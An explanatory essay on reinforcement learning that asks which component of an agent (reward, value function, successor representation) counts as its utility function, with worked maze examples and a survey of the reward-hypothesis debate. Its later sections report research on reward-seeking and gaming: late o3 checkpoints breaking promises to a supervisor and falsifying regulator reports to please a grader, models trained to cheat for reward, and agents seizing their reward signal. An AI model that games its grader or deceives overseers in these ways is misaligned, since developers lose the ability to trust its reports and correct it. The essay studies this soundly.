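# Reward functions, value functions and successor representations: which part of a reinforcement learner is its utility function?

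## How a reinforcement learner works, and what it means to ask for its goal

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that studies how a program can learn to act by trial and error. The program, called an agent, takes an action, observes what follows and receives a number called the reward. Nobody tells it which actions are correct. It has to find a way of acting that brings as much reward as possible over the long run, including reward that arrives many steps after the action that led to it. Engineers have trained game-playing programs, robots and language models this way, and psychologists and neuroscientists use the same mathematics to describe how animals learn.

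A reinforcement learner usually has more than one way of scoring situations as better or worse. Its reward function scores what happens now, and its value function predicts how much reward will follow. Some agents compute that prediction using a successor representation, a table of how often the agent expects to occupy each state, starting from its present one. Chess programs use a related evaluation function, which scores a position without searching further from it. Each of these resembles what economists and philosophers call a utility function, a numerical ranking of outcomes that expresses what someone wants. Someone could know every line of an agent's code and still be unsure which of these functions or representations, if any, to call its goal.

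### States, actions, rewards and returns

The usual formal setting is the Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, transition probabilities and a reward function. The transition probabilities, written P(s′ | s, a), give the chance of arriving in state s′ after taking action a in state s. "Markov" means that these chances depend only on the present state and action, not on how the agent reached that state. The reward function assigns a number to each state or transition as it occurs.

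Authors disagree about where the reward comes from. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2025), a survey of the field, follows the common convention for Markov decision processes, in which the environment sends the reward to the agent. But in the survey's general picture of an agent, the agent computes the reward itself by comparing its internal state with an internal goal. Lu, Van Roy and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning, Bit by Bit*, define reward as a function of the agent's own history, actions and observations, and introduce it as a representation of the agent's preferences. The arithmetic hardly changes between these conventions, but the wording of each already suggests an answer to whose goal the reward expresses.

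A small maze illustrates the definitions. From the start square, the agent can go left or right. Going left takes it to the left arm and then to food, while going right takes it to the right arm and then to water. Food has a reward of 10, water 4, and every other state 0. The agent collects the reward for being at the food or water, and the episode then ends. Every move succeeds, so all transition probabilities are 1 or 0.

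The agent's task is to maximise the return, which is the sum of all future rewards with later ones discounted:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The agent multiplies a reward by the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, once for each step of delay. If γ is 0.9 and the food is two steps from the start, the return is 0.9 × 0.9 × 10 = 8.1 for going left and 0.9 × 0.9 × 4 = 3.24 for going right.

Discounting keeps the sum of rewards finite when an agent might go on for ever, and it favours quick routes. Murphy gives the example of an agent with a discount factor γ of 0.99 and a single final reward of 1. The discounted reward is 0.86 if the agent arrives in 15 steps and 0.84 if it takes 17. At γ = 0 the agent considers only immediate reward, so in the maze it would have no reason to turn either way, because neither turn brings any reward at once. Murphy also points out that one can read the discount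 factor as an assumption that the interaction has a probability of 1 − γ of ending at the next step. So γ = 0.9 might express either mild impatience or an expectation that one step in ten will be the last. The calculation is the same on both readings, but the first makes γ part of what the agent wants and the second makes it part of what the agent believes.

### Policies and values

A policy is the rule by which the agent picks an action in each state. It may be a simple table or the result of a long computation, and it may involve chance. The policy is enough to determine how the agent behaves. This is one reason behaviour can look purposeful even when nobody can identify a purpose inside the agent.

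The value function V gives the expected return from a state under a given policy, so a state's value can change with the policy even when the rewards stay the same. If the agent always goes left, the start is worth 8.1. If it always goes right, the start is worth 3.24, and if it tosses a fair coin, the start is worth the average of the two, 5.67. Where no policy is mentioned, V means the value under the best policy available.

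The action value Q is the expected return from taking an action in a state and following the policy afterwards. At the start of the maze, Q(start, left) = 8.1 and Q(start, right) = 3.24.

Values obey a simple consistency condition, the Bellman equation:

V(s) = r(s) + γE[V(s′)]

In words, a state is worth the reward it gives plus the discounted worth of whatever comes next. E is the average over possible next states, weighted by their probabilities. We can use the equation to compute values backwards from the end of the episode. Nothing follows the food, so it is worth its own reward, 10. The left arm gives no reward and leads to the food, so it is worth 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9. Water is worth 4, and the right arm 0.9 × 4 = 3.6. The start is worth 0.9 × 9 = 8.1 if the agent goes left. The equation for the best policy makes this choice explicit by taking the maximum over actions instead of the average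 over the policy's actions. Murphy notes that the optimal value function is the only solution of this second equation.

The averaging makes no difference in a maze where every move succeeds, but it matters when outcomes are uncertain. Suppose the left arm led to food with probability 0.7 and otherwise to an empty box. The left arm would then be worth 0.9 × 0.7 × 10 = 6.3, still well above the right arm. Turning right would become the better choice only if the probability of food fell below 0.4.

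### Learning the values from experience

An agent that knows the transition probabilities and the rewards can solve the Bellman equation directly. Most learners begin without that knowledge and have to estimate values from what happens to them. Temporal-difference (TD) learning does this one step at a time. After each move from a state s to a next state s′, the agent adjusts its estimate for s:

V(s) ← V(s) + η[r(s) + γV(s′) − V(s)]

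The expression in brackets is the TD error. It is the difference between the agent's old estimate for s and a slightly better informed one, which is the reward the agent has just received plus the discounted estimate for the state it has just reached. The learning rate η sets how far the old estimate moves towards the new one. At η = 1 the agent replaces the old estimate, and at η = 0.5 it moves the estimate halfway.

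Suppose the agent starts with every estimate at zero, uses a learning rate of 0.5, and goes left in three successive episodes. In the first episode, the estimates for the start and the left arm stay at zero, because neither state gives a reward and each leads to a state with an estimate of zero. The TD error at the food is 10, so the estimate for food rises to 5. In the second episode, the left arm leads to a state with an estimate of 5, so its TD error is 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 and its estimate rises to 2.25. The estimate for food rises to 7.5. The estimate for the start doesn't change until the third episode. The left arm now has an estimate of 2.25, so the TD error for the start is 0.9 × 2.25 = 2.025 and its estimate rises to about 1.01.

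| State | Reward | Estimate after episode 1 | After episode 2 | After episode 3 | Exact value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.01 | 8.1 |
| Left arm | 0 | 0 | 2.25 | 4.5 | 9 |
| Food | 10 | 5 | 7.5 | 8.75 | 10 |
| Right arm | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3.6 |
| Water | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |

Value spreads backwards from the food, one state per episode. Murphy works through a similar case, a corridor of three squares with a reward of 1 at the end, γ = 0.9 and a learning rate of 1. The action value next to the goal reaches 1 in the first episode, the one before it reaches 0.9 in the second, and the one before that reaches 0.81 in the third. The learning rate in the food-and-water maze is lower, so the estimates rise more slowly. After ten trips to the left, they are roughly 7.66 for the start, 8.90 for the left arm and 9.99 for the food.

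A Monte Carlo learner can reach the same numbers by waiting until the episode is over and then moving each estimate towards the return that followed. In the maze it would raise all three states in the first episode, to 4.05, 4.5 and 5. The drawbacks, as Murphy explains, are that a whole return adds up many chance events, so it varies widely between episodes, and that some tasks never end. TD learning avoids both problems by updating each estimate from another, which is called bootstrapping. It converges to the exact values under suitable conditions if the agent keeps a separate number for each state, but the estimates can grow without limit if the agent uses a neural network instead of a table.

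"Value function" can therefore mean either the true expected return from each state, which exists whether or not any agent has computed it, or the agent's stored estimate of that return, which may be badly wrong. After three episodes, the agent's estimate for the start is 1.01, while the exact value is 8.1. Its estimate for water is 0 because it has never been there.

Errors of this kind can persist. If an agent happened to turn right first and afterwards always chose the action with the higher estimate, its estimate for turning right would soon rise above zero while its estimate for turning left stayed at zero. It could then keep turning right for water forever and never find the food on the left. Most learners therefore explore, for instance by choosing an action at random in a small share of cases.

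### Model-free and model-based choice

An agent can't choose an action from a table of state values alone. To use V at the start, it also has to know that turning left leads to the left arm. One of two broad solutions is to store action values, as a model-free agent does. It learns Q(start, left) and Q(start, right) by an update much like the one above. To act, it looks up the two numbers and takes the action with the larger one. It doesn't consult anything about food, water or the layout of the maze at that point, because learning has already built their effects into the values.

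A model-based agent stores the rewards and a model of what leads to what, and works out values when it needs them. At the start, it would trace the left turn to the arm and on to the food, discount the food's reward of 10 twice, do the same for the water, and compare 8.1 with 3.24. This takes more computation at the moment of choice, and the number of branches to trace grows quickly in a large world. The two agents behave identically once learning is complete, as long as the maze doesn't change.

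Some learners fit neither description neatly. Policy-gradient methods adjust the policy directly and need not contain a value function. In actor-critic methods, an "actor" holds the policy and picks the actions, while a "critic" holds a value function and uses it to train the actor. The part that chooses actions therefore differs from one algorithm to the next, even among algorithms that have the same reward function and reach the same bowl of food.

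### What a utility function is

In decision theory, a utility function U assigns a number to each outcome so that the agent's choices maximise the expected value of those numbers. If action a leads to outcome o with probability P(o | a), the expected utility of a is the sum of P(o | a) × U(o) over all outcomes, and the agent takes the action with the highest expected utility.

Utilities represent more than the order of an agent's preferences. If food has a utility of 10, water 4 and an empty box 0, the agent is indifferent between water for certain and a 40 per cent chance of food with nothing otherwise. This is the same probability at which the two arms of the maze came out equal. The scale is arbitrary, though, because doubling every utility or adding the same constant to every outcome does not change any of the agent's choices.

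A utility function in this sense summarizes an agent's preferences and need not be stored anywhere in the agent. Decision theory starts from preferences among gambles. A classic theorem shows that if these preferences are consistent in certain respects (someone who prefers A to B and B to C must also prefer A to C, for example), then some utility function reproduces them, regardless of the mechanism behind them. A person's preferences could meet these conditions even if no neuron in their brain recorded utilities.

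Murphy describes choosing a policy that maximises the expected sum of rewards as an instance of the principle of maximum expected utility. On this reading, an outcome is the whole course of an episode. The return is the utility of that course, the value function is expected utility, and the reward is the contribution of a single step. Lu and colleagues similarly say that the reward function expresses preferences over one time step, while the agent's preferences may depend on its entire experience. They consider expected return over a long horizon the natural way to assess a policy.

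This translation describes the designer's problem well, but it is less helpful for describing the agent that training produces. After three episodes, the agent's estimate for the start is 1.01, which is not the expected utility of any policy in the maze, since every policy that reaches either bowl yields at least 3.24. The translation also does not identify a single component of the agent as its utility function. The return is a sum over a history, and typically no part of the program lists the returns for all possible histories. The program does contain a rule for rewards and a store of estimates, and each has some claim to the role that utility plays in the theory.

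### Four questions for any candidate

We cannot identify a reinforcement learner's goal from its behaviour alone, because different reward functions can make exactly the same behaviour optimal. Even an investigator who could inspect the whole algorithm, including every stored number and update rule, would still have to ask whether one part of it is the agent's goal.

Calling something a "goal" ordinarily implies several things about it, and some of these can be true without the others more easily in a learning program than in a person. Four questions make these implications explicit.

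1. Does it select the actions? A goal should have some hold on conduct. If an engineer could alter a component at the moment of choice without ever changing what the agent does, then that component does not directly govern the choice, whatever part it played earlier. In the model-free agent the comparison between 8.1 and 3.24 involves action values only. In the model-based agent the rewards themselves enter the calculation.

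2. Does learning take it as given, or correct it as experience corrects a belief? Someone who believes that the shop is open, and finds it shut, has made a mistake about the world and ought to change the belief. Someone who wants the shop to be open has made no mistake. The estimate of 1.01 for the start behaves like a belief in this respect, since further trips push it towards 8.1. No trip through the maze pushes the 10 for food towards anything. There is a complication in the model-based case, where the agent may have to learn what the rewards are. Its stored copy of the reward function is then open to correction as well, although the rule that generates the rewards is not.

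3. Does it mark what the agent wants for its own sake? Philosophers distinguish terminal goals, which an agent wants for themselves, from instrumental goals, which it wants as a means to something else. The left arm has a value of 9, more than twice the value of water, and there is nothing in it to eat or drink. Anyone who read the values as a list of the agent's final ends would conclude that it prized an empty corridor above water.

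4. Does it still pick out the same outcomes when the world's workings change? Let someone swap the two bowls overnight, so that the left arm leads to water and the right arm to food. A person who wanted food yesterday wants food today, and needs only to learn the new way to it. A component that specifies the goal should likewise go on favouring the food, while a component that favours the left arm has turned out to be about the route.

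Some of these questions are easier to reject than others. A strict decision theorist might accept the first in a loose form and dismiss the rest, arguing that a utility function summarises choices and need not correspond to anything inside the agent. That position is coherent, but it leaves the original question about the parts of the algorithm unanswered. It also gives little basis for predicting what the agent would do in an unfamiliar maze, and making such predictions is a large part of why people use the idea of a goal. Those who do expect an inner counterpart may find that no single component meets all four demands.

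### Reading values off a brain

The question matters in practice to anyone who hopes to infer a person's values from their brain. June Ku's *Formal Metaethics and Metasemantics for AI Alignment* proposes a procedure for this, assuming unlimited computing power and a complete causal model of the world and the adult human brains in it. An AI system would first find the decision algorithm that a brain implements, which is the one that mirrors the brain's causal processes, best compresses its behaviour, and gives the most charitable interpretation of the person, as someone with coherent beliefs and sensible means to their ends. The system would then work out what the algorithm's terms refer to. Ku's longer 2019 outline, *New MetaEthical.AI Summary and Q&A at UC Berkeley*, adds that the utility function that counts is the one the algorithm would arrive at if it made better decisions by its own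 higher-order standards, undistorted by noise or bias.

If the first step succeeds and the algorithm resembles a TD learner, some part of the learner has to count as its preferences, because Ku's scheme describes a brain in terms of credences and preferences. If that part is the stored values, the scheme may conclude that a person who walks to the bakery every morning values the street that leads there. If it is the reward function, the scheme may conclude that the person values whatever internal signal the brain treats as reward. In the discussion of Ku's 2021 post, *25 min talk on metaethical ai with questions from stuart*, a commenter raised a related worry about humans whose brains someone had wired up for constant pleasure. The commenter argued that a new superintelligence that met such a human first might conclude that people value pleasant brain states, while one that first met humans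 in their ancestral surroundings might conclude that they value nutritious food or healthy babies, even though the brains would be basically the same.

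## The case for and against the reward function

Introductions to reinforcement learning usually describe the agent as trying to maximise reward, which makes the reward function the obvious candidate for its goal. Three premises support this view: the theory defines successful learning as maximising return, values derive from reward and not the reverse, and learning never changes the reward function. All three hold in the standard formalism, but people disagree about how much they imply about the system that training produces.

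### Why reward looks like the goal

In a Markov decision process, a policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher expected return. The reward function therefore helps determine what counts as acting well. Raising the reward for water from 4 to 14 in the food-and-water maze would make turning right the best first move, with a return of 0.81 × 14 = 11.34 against 8.1 for turning left. Scrambling the agent's stored estimates might make it behave badly for a while, but wouldn't change which move is best.

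Values depend on reward in a similar way, since the Bellman equation determines them once the rewards, transition probabilities, discount factor and policy are fixed. Rewards can also be calculated from values, because r(s) = V(s) − γE[V(s′)]. Someone who knew the exact values could work out that the left arm has a reward of 9 − 0.9 × 10 = 0. The priority of reward therefore comes from how a TD learner works, which is by receiving rewards and building its value estimates from them. Even then, the rewards are not unique, since potential-based shaping changes them without changing the optimal policies.

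The third premise holds because TD learning corrects the agent's estimates, much as experience corrects beliefs, and leaves the rewards alone.

### Whether a reward function can express every goal

The argument also assumes that goals can be expressed as rewards. The computer scientist Richard Sutton proposed that they always can. His reward hypothesis is that everything people mean by goals and purposes amounts to maximising the expected sum of a single number that the agent receives over time. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) works out exactly when this is true.

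They treat a goal as a set of preferences over histories, where a history is a finite sequence of observations and actions, and over gambles between histories. The environment does not appear in the definition. It only limits which histories the agent can bring about. Bowling and colleagues then ask which preferences some reward function can reproduce, and begin with the four standard axioms of expected utility theory:

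- Completeness: for any two gambles, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: the agent's preferences never run in a circle.
- Independence: if the agent prefers food to water, it also prefers a coin flip between food and an empty box to the same flip between water and an empty box.
- Continuity: if one outcome lies between two others in the agent's ranking, some gamble on the outer two is exactly as good as the middle one. The 40 per cent chance of food that matched a certain drink of water was a gamble of this kind.

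These axioms guarantee a utility function u over histories. A reward function follows easily, since the reward for each step can be the amount by which that step raises the utility of the history so far. But this reward may depend on the agent's entire history. Reinforcement learning normally uses Markov rewards, which depend only on the latest step, and these require a fifth axiom.

Bowling and colleagues call this axiom temporal γ-indifference. Suppose the agent prefers one continuation, A, to another, B. If the same step t comes before both, the axiom requires the strength of the preference to shrink by a factor γ(t) between 0 and 1. In the maze, food is worth 6 more than water. If the agent must first walk through an empty arm in both cases, the difference becomes 9 − 3.6 = 5.4, which is 0.9 × 6. The axiom expresses this through gambles, so it does not have to assume that utilities already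 exist. With γ = 0.9, the agent must be indifferent between a 53 per cent chance of delayed food with immediate water otherwise, and a 53 per cent chance of delayed water with immediate food otherwise. Both gambles are worth about 6.63.

Their theorem states that preferences satisfy all five axioms if and only if there are a reward function r and a discount function γ such that

u(t followed by h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h)

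and the agent prefers whichever gamble has the higher expected u. Here the discount comes from the preferences themselves, so this theorem places γ with what the agent wants and not with what it believes about when the episode will end.

Some recognisable goals fail the test. For example, an agent may want food after water and water after food. A drink at the start reverses its preference between the two continuations, but a discount factor can only shrink or erase a preference. A designer could fix this by letting the agent observe what it last consumed. Other failures are more fundamental. Completeness rules out having no view on how justice compares with mercy, which is different from being indifferent between them. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that accepting the reward hypothesis means excluding goals that are incomparable or share no common scale. *On the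 Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) shows that no Markov reward can express certain tasks in certain environments, though it also gives efficient algorithms for checking whether a suitable reward exists.

The theorem therefore supports the reward function as a language for goals, within limits. But it constructs a reward function from preferences, and doesn't show that an agent trained on that reward function will have those preferences. Bowling and colleagues distinguish "subjective" goals, which belong to the agent, from "objective" goals, which belong to its designer, and observe that in practice the relevant preferences are often the designer's. A reward function could record a designer's wishes perfectly without determining what the trained agent pursues.

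### A goal that the agent cannot learn its way out of

Sripada makes a stronger claim for reward in *Reinforcement Learning and the Limits of Moral Responsibility*. He argues that the reward function, which a designer or biology specifies in advance, determines what the agent seeks for its own sake. Suppose cheese has a reward of 10 and grapes have 0. The agent might pick the grapes by accident, or because it doesn't know which path leads to the cheese. But an agent that has an accurate value function and makes no mistakes can only choose the cheese. Sripada argues that an agent with a bad reward function can likewise do good only by accident or through ignorance, and so is not truly responsible for the bad things it does.

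The agent cannot learn a better reward function either. A machine learning algorithm has an objective function, which sets the criterion of success, and parameters, which training adjusts to meet it. Without the criterion the agent would have nothing to learn from, so Sripada concludes that learning cannot replace it. A bigger world or some randomness in the agent's choices would not change this. A higher-order reward function could select among lower-order ones, but then the higher-order function stays fixed. A designer might give the agent a purely formal target, such as "do whatever morality requires", and let it work out the details by reasoning. But an argument against deception would not persuade an agent that started with "do whatever your selfish interests require".

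Sripada rejects a comparison between rewards and the starting opinions of a Bayesian, someone who revises degrees of belief in proportion to the evidence. An optimist might draw this comparison because two Bayesians who start far apart will usually converge if they see enough evidence, so perhaps two learners with different reward functions would converge on the right aims. Sripada argues that degrees of belief correspond instead to values and policies, which learning adjusts, and that reward corresponds to the rule that scores beliefs for accuracy, which no amount of evidence changes.

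This argument is convincing about the learning process but less so about the agent, because the phrase "knowingly and competently" presupposes that the agent's own standard of success is the reward function. If training has produced a system that likes grapes, choosing grapes is competent by that system's standard, even if it scores poorly by the designer's.

### Trained by reward, or aiming at it

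Mikulik (2019), in *Utility ≠ Reward*, distinguishes what a process optimises a system for from what the system itself optimises. A manufacturer may carefully optimise a bottle cap, but the cap pursues nothing. Evolution selected humans for replication, and humans do pursue goals, but rarely replication itself. If they did, far more people would donate sperm and eggs.

Mikulik's main example is an agent that receives reward for reaching the exit door in a series of mazes where the door is always red. The engineers then freeze its policy and move it to new mazes with blue doors and red objects. The agent might still go to the doors, it might break down and twitch or walk into walls, or it might head skilfully for the red objects. Anyone willing to speak of goals would want to say that an agent that went to the doors was after doors and one that went to the red objects was after red things,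 even though both would have earned full reward during training under the same reward function.

The reason lies in how reward enters the system. A simple policy-gradient method adjusts the parameters w of a policy π by the rule

w ← w + ηG∇log π(a | s)

where G is the return that followed action a, and the last factor is the direction of change that makes this action more likely. Suppose a policy for the food-and-water maze turns left half the time, and has one adjustable score for each turn. After one trip to the left, with a return of 8.1 and a learning rate of 0.1, the probability of turning left rises to about 0.69. Had the agent gone right, the return of 3.24 would have raised the probability of turning right to about 0.58. The return sets the size of the adjustment and then drops out. An engineer who deleted the reward function after training would not change a single move.

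Mikulik infers that reward cannot be the policy's objective because a system cannot pursue something it has no direct access to. This inference is slightly too strong. People pursue the welfare of distant relatives without direct access to it, because they can represent it. So reward could be a trained policy's objective only if the policy had come to represent reward, which Mikulik allows for.

Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, goes further and denies that reward is a utility function at all. A utility function ranks outcomes. Reward, on this account, is a reinforcement schedule that strengthens some of the computations in a network, so that the agent takes certain kinds of action in certain situations. When someone enjoys a pizza with friends, the reward strengthens the thoughts they had been having, perhaps that the shop was nearby or that it would be fun to see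 the friends. It strengthens thoughts about reward only if they had been having some. A robot that gets a reward whenever it puts rubbish in a bin will come to notice rubbish and pick it up. If it later learns that a button produces the reward, it has no obvious reason to press the button.

One could object that training selects for agents that get a lot of reward. Turner answers that it selects equally for whatever correlates with reward in the training environment. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) demonstrates this effect in a small simulation. The reward depended only on an action's quality, but the experimenters had correlated a separate trait with quality. The trait became more common during training when the correlation was positive and rarer when it was negative. It could not spread if no available action displayed it. The results closely followed the Price equation,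 which biologists use to relate the spread of a trait to its correlation with reproductive success. So an agent may acquire a tendency that is not part of its reward function.

Turner points out that the theorems proving certain algorithms converge to an optimal policy assume very thorough exploration, so they don't guarantee that every trained agent maximises reward. An agent that had to try everything would soon do something fatal, and a person may never try cocaine, however rewarding it would be. The maze agent likewise settles for water because it has never gone left.

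### Replies, and agents that plan

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, objected in the comments on Turner's essay that a system that understood the world well would earn more reward by choosing actions it expected to be rewarded than by trying to complete the task. Gradient descent should then favour the reward-directed policy over time. A policy aimed at completing the task could do equally well only if the actions that best completed the task always earned the most reward in training, which Christiano called an extremely strong condition. Lukas Finnveden gave the example of an AI system that learns from human ratings and can almost always score slightly better by working out which answer the rater will like.

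Steve Byrnes, who works on brain-like AI, took an intermediate position in the same discussion. If early successes always coincide with reward, an agent might come to want the successes, the reward, or both, and which is hard to predict. Byrnes would therefore soften the thesis to say that the agent won't *necessarily* try to maximise reward. This softer claim seems right. Christiano's argument depends on small mismatches between task and reward occurring often enough for training to act on them, while Turner's depends on the agent acquiring other aims first and then protecting them.

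Turner later limited the essay's claims to model-free policy-gradient methods, and agents that plan are a harder case. Jacob Cannell argued in the comments that an agent able to predict the effects of its own future learning could also predict its future reward, and would reasonably choose the more rewarding option unless it had another reason not to. Turner replied that people recognised vices as self-reinforcing long before anyone knew about the brain's reward circuits, so an agent might foresee how an action would change it and avoid that action. Turner also accepts that AIXI, a theoretical agent defined to maximise its reward signal, would seize control of that signal, but doubts that real trained systems come close to AIXI.

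Whether a planner pursues the reward signal itself depends on what its model of reward represents. Suppose the food-and-water maze also contains a switch that sets the reward signal to 100. A model-free agent that has never touched the switch goes on turning left. So does a planner with a stored list that gives food a reward of 10, water 4 and everything else 0. But a planner that has learned to predict the signal itself, and knows what the switch does, heads for the switch. The same rule generates rewards for all three agents, but only the last pursues the signal, and it does so because of its model. If the planner with the list pressed the switch by chance and could revise its list, it would come to favour the switch too.

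Chris van Merwijk, who collaborated with Mikulik, raised a different doubt in the comments on Turner's essay. One person might call reward an objective that affects behaviour only by reinforcing existing computations, while another might say it is not an objective because that is all it does. Van Merwijk could see no difference between these views about how the learner works. On that reading, the dispute is partly about how to use the word "objective", but whether a trained system would press the switch is a factual question.

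### Evidence from language models

For several years there were no measurements to test these arguments, because a system that wants approval from its grader (the automated process that scores its outputs) and one that wants to do what its developers intend behave identically whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separated the two by changing what a model believed about its grader. They define reward-seeking as the degree to which a model represents its grader and acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards.

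The researchers made two copies of the same model and trained each on thousands of invented documents, such as memos, news articles and academic papers. One set described a grader that rewards a certain style of code and users who prefer the opposite style. The other set swapped these preferences. Both copies then did ordinary coding tasks. The researchers measured how often each copy used the first style, and took the difference between the two rates as the model's leaning towards the grader. The documents had to include a second party with conflicting preferences because, in earlier trials with only one party, models inferred that users probably liked whatever the grader liked, so a model trying to please users looked like one trying to please its grader.

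Højmark and colleagues applied the method to four checkpoints (saved stages) of one reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3 model. The run aimed to improve capabilities and included no safety training. They trained 36 copies of each checkpoint, one for each combination of three style choices, two directions and six pairings drawn from the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional EU law. They then tested the copies on 14 sets of coding tasks. In every pairing that included the grader, the average leaning towards the grader grew from the early to the late checkpoints. The other pairings changed comparatively little. The growth was clear on some sets of tasks and uncertain on others.

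They then replaced code style with honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain tool, and could finish its task only by breaking the promise. These are the rates at which it did so:

| Checkpoint | Believes the grader rewards completing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

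In both conditions the grader favoured the opposite of what OpenAI's leadership wanted, so the late model mostly acted as the grader favoured and against its developers' wishes. A second test, in which the model could avoid trouble by falsifying reports to a regulator, gave a similar pattern. The differences are more informative than the rates, since even the documents that favoured task completion made the early model break fewer promises than before, perhaps because they discussed honesty so much.

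To check the method, the researchers trained one copy of gpt-oss-120b, a smaller OpenAI model, to please the grader, another to please users and a third to please the company's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method correctly identified whom each copy had been trained to please. On three other sets of tasks, the user-pleasing copy leaned slightly towards the grader, which the researchers attribute to weak training of that copy. They also tested models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained to cheat for reward. This training raised the average leaning towards the grader from 33 to 86 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b, and from 2 to 15 in the Chinese model Kimi K2.5. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, a shorter account of the study, notes that the small change in Kimi matches Redwood's impression that the model had absorbed the cheating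 less thoroughly.

These results count against confident predictions that reinforcement learning will not produce systems that aim at reward. They also do not support the simple view that the reward function is the goal, because early and late checkpoints from a single training run differ greatly in how far they follow the grader. Højmark and colleagues considered whether the early model had the same goal but was worse at using what it had read. They found that explanations of this kind, including better absorption of the documents and longer reasoning, did not adequately account for the change. Their definition leaves open whether a model wants approval for its own sake or as a means to something else, such as avoiding modification.

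The effect did not appear when vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried the same method on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after its reinforcement learning. An agent can also earn high reward without seeking it. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, gives the example of a well-known game-playing agent whose boat spun in circles. The agent earned a lot of reward in a way its designers had not intended, but it had no concept of a reward to seek. Conversely, a reward-seeking model might behave impeccably because it suspects that a grader would catch it cheating.

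*Physics of RL*, from earlier in 2026, uses a mathematical toy model to suggest why training runs might differ. It divides a model's attempts at a task into those that involve reasoning about reward and those that rely on task-specific skills. Each approach improves with practice, and training favours whichever earns more reward. In a single environment, reasoning about reward comes to dominate if it starts out sufficiently better or improves much faster. With many varied environments, it has a further advantage if skill at working out what a grader rewards carries over from one environment to the next. Even a model that rarely reasons about reward at first can then end up doing so habitually. The toy model rests on strong assumptions, including that practice at one approach never helps the other.

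Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026) introduces a formal framework for measuring the training pressures that make a trait more common, and tests it on several reinforcement learning pipelines and models. If such measurements succeed, they may show that what a system has come to pursue differs from one training run to the next. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that reward-seeking belongs to a family of motivations that training would favour about equally, so reward may not be the only thing to look for.

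### What reward corresponds to in people

An artificial agent's designer writes its reward function, but nobody has written one for people, so it is unclear what the term would refer to in a human. De Font-Reaulx (2026), in *Evidentialism about Reward*, identifies two demands on any answer. The functional demand is that reward should supply the signals from which the brain updates its values, which requires something simple enough to be innate. The normative demand is that reward should be what the agent is ultimately trying to get. Standard reinforcement learning assumes that a single number meets both demands.

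Nativism meets the functional demand. It identifies reward with the signals that people are born to produce in response to things like high-calorie food, sex and bodily harm. Everything else, including money, gains value by predicting these signals. This account fits TD learning well, but it treats science and love as roundabout ways of obtaining the signals that come with food and sex. Philosophers have long made the same complaint about psychological hedonism, the theory that people pursue only their own pleasure.

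Self-stimulation is a further problem for nativism. In the 1950s James Olds and Peter Milner found that rats would repeatedly press a lever to send current through electrodes in their own brains, and writers on AI now call it "wireheading" when any agent stimulates its reward signal directly. If the signal is the goal, the best possible life consists of pressing such a lever. De Font-Reaulx objects that people regard such behaviour, including compulsive scrolling, as pathological and can resist it on reflection. This is good evidence that people want more than the signal, but it does not show that they are indifferent to it. Turner suspects that if people could have only a pizza or the pleasure of eating one, most would choose the pleasure unless they were very hungry.

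The philosopher Timothy Schroeder, in *Three Faces of Desire* (2004), keeps the link between desire and the reward system without concluding that people want the reward signal. He regards being moved to act, and feeling pleasure when a desire is satisfied, as typical effects of desire. Wanting something for its own sake, in his view, is the mind's treating it as a reward, so that representing it drives the brain's reward-based learning. The thing wanted can be a friend's recovery as easily as a sweet taste, and the person wants the recovery itself. A drawback of this view is that a creature could pursue something steadily all its life without counting as wanting it for its own sake, if its learning system did not treat that thing as a reward.

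On the goal-based view, reward is the satisfaction of goals that people have acquired, such as proving a theorem or seeing their children flourish. De Font-Reaulx attributes this view to the cognitive scientists Keno Juechems and Christopher Summerfield, who proposed in 2019 that animals compare their present state with a desired one and act to reduce the distance. The view easily meets the normative demand. But people presumably acquire new goals by learning, and learning needs a target, which the goals were supposed to provide. De Font-Reaulx adds that the wish to prove a theorem plays a very different role in the mind from the taste of sugar, so it is doubtful that both are reward in the same sense.

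Sripada suggests where the goals may come from. A child may start with an innate liking for athletic display and for the company of a parent and friends. Watching football with them can attach the child's reward signals to a particular team, the Detroit Lions, whose wins are rewarding from then on. Sripada's description of the reward function as prespecified is therefore shorthand for a prespecified basis on which such attachments form. This is plausible, but it weakens the premise that learning never revises reward. The fan wants a Lions win for its own sake, a desire nobody is born with, so only the disposition to form such attachments stays fixed.

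de Font-Reaulx's own proposal, evidentialism, gives the two jobs to different things. Reward signals are evidence about a hidden quantity, "basic value", which the mind represents and tries to maximise. The signal that light produces on the retina helps the brain estimate how far away an object is, but what the brain represents is the distance, not the retinal signal. Reward signals stand in the same relation to basic value. A person who stimulates the signal directly is then manufacturing misleading evidence, much as someone might stage an optical illusion for their own eyes, and there is no reason to want that.

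In the formal version, an unknown parameter θ determines the basic value u_θ(s, a, s′) of taking action a in state s and arriving in s′. The agent never observes the true parameter, θ*. It receives observations whose probabilities depend on θ, updates its beliefs about θ by Bayes' rule, and estimates values by averaging over the possibilities. A simpler agent can put the observed signal o where the reward would normally go in the TD update:

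V(s) ← V(s) + η[o + γV(s′) − V(s)]

For an agent that keeps a separate estimate for each state, the standard convergence results still apply if the signal is unbiased, meaning that its average for each transition equals the basic value of that transition. Suppose a meal has a basic value of 2 and the signal is 1 half the time and 3 the other half. With enough experience and a suitably shrinking learning rate, the meal's contribution to the estimate settles at 2. The method fails if the signal is biased. If basic value depends on healthy eating but the signal responds to sugar, a cake with a basic value of −1 might produce a signal of 3 every time, and its contribution to the estimate would settle at 3.

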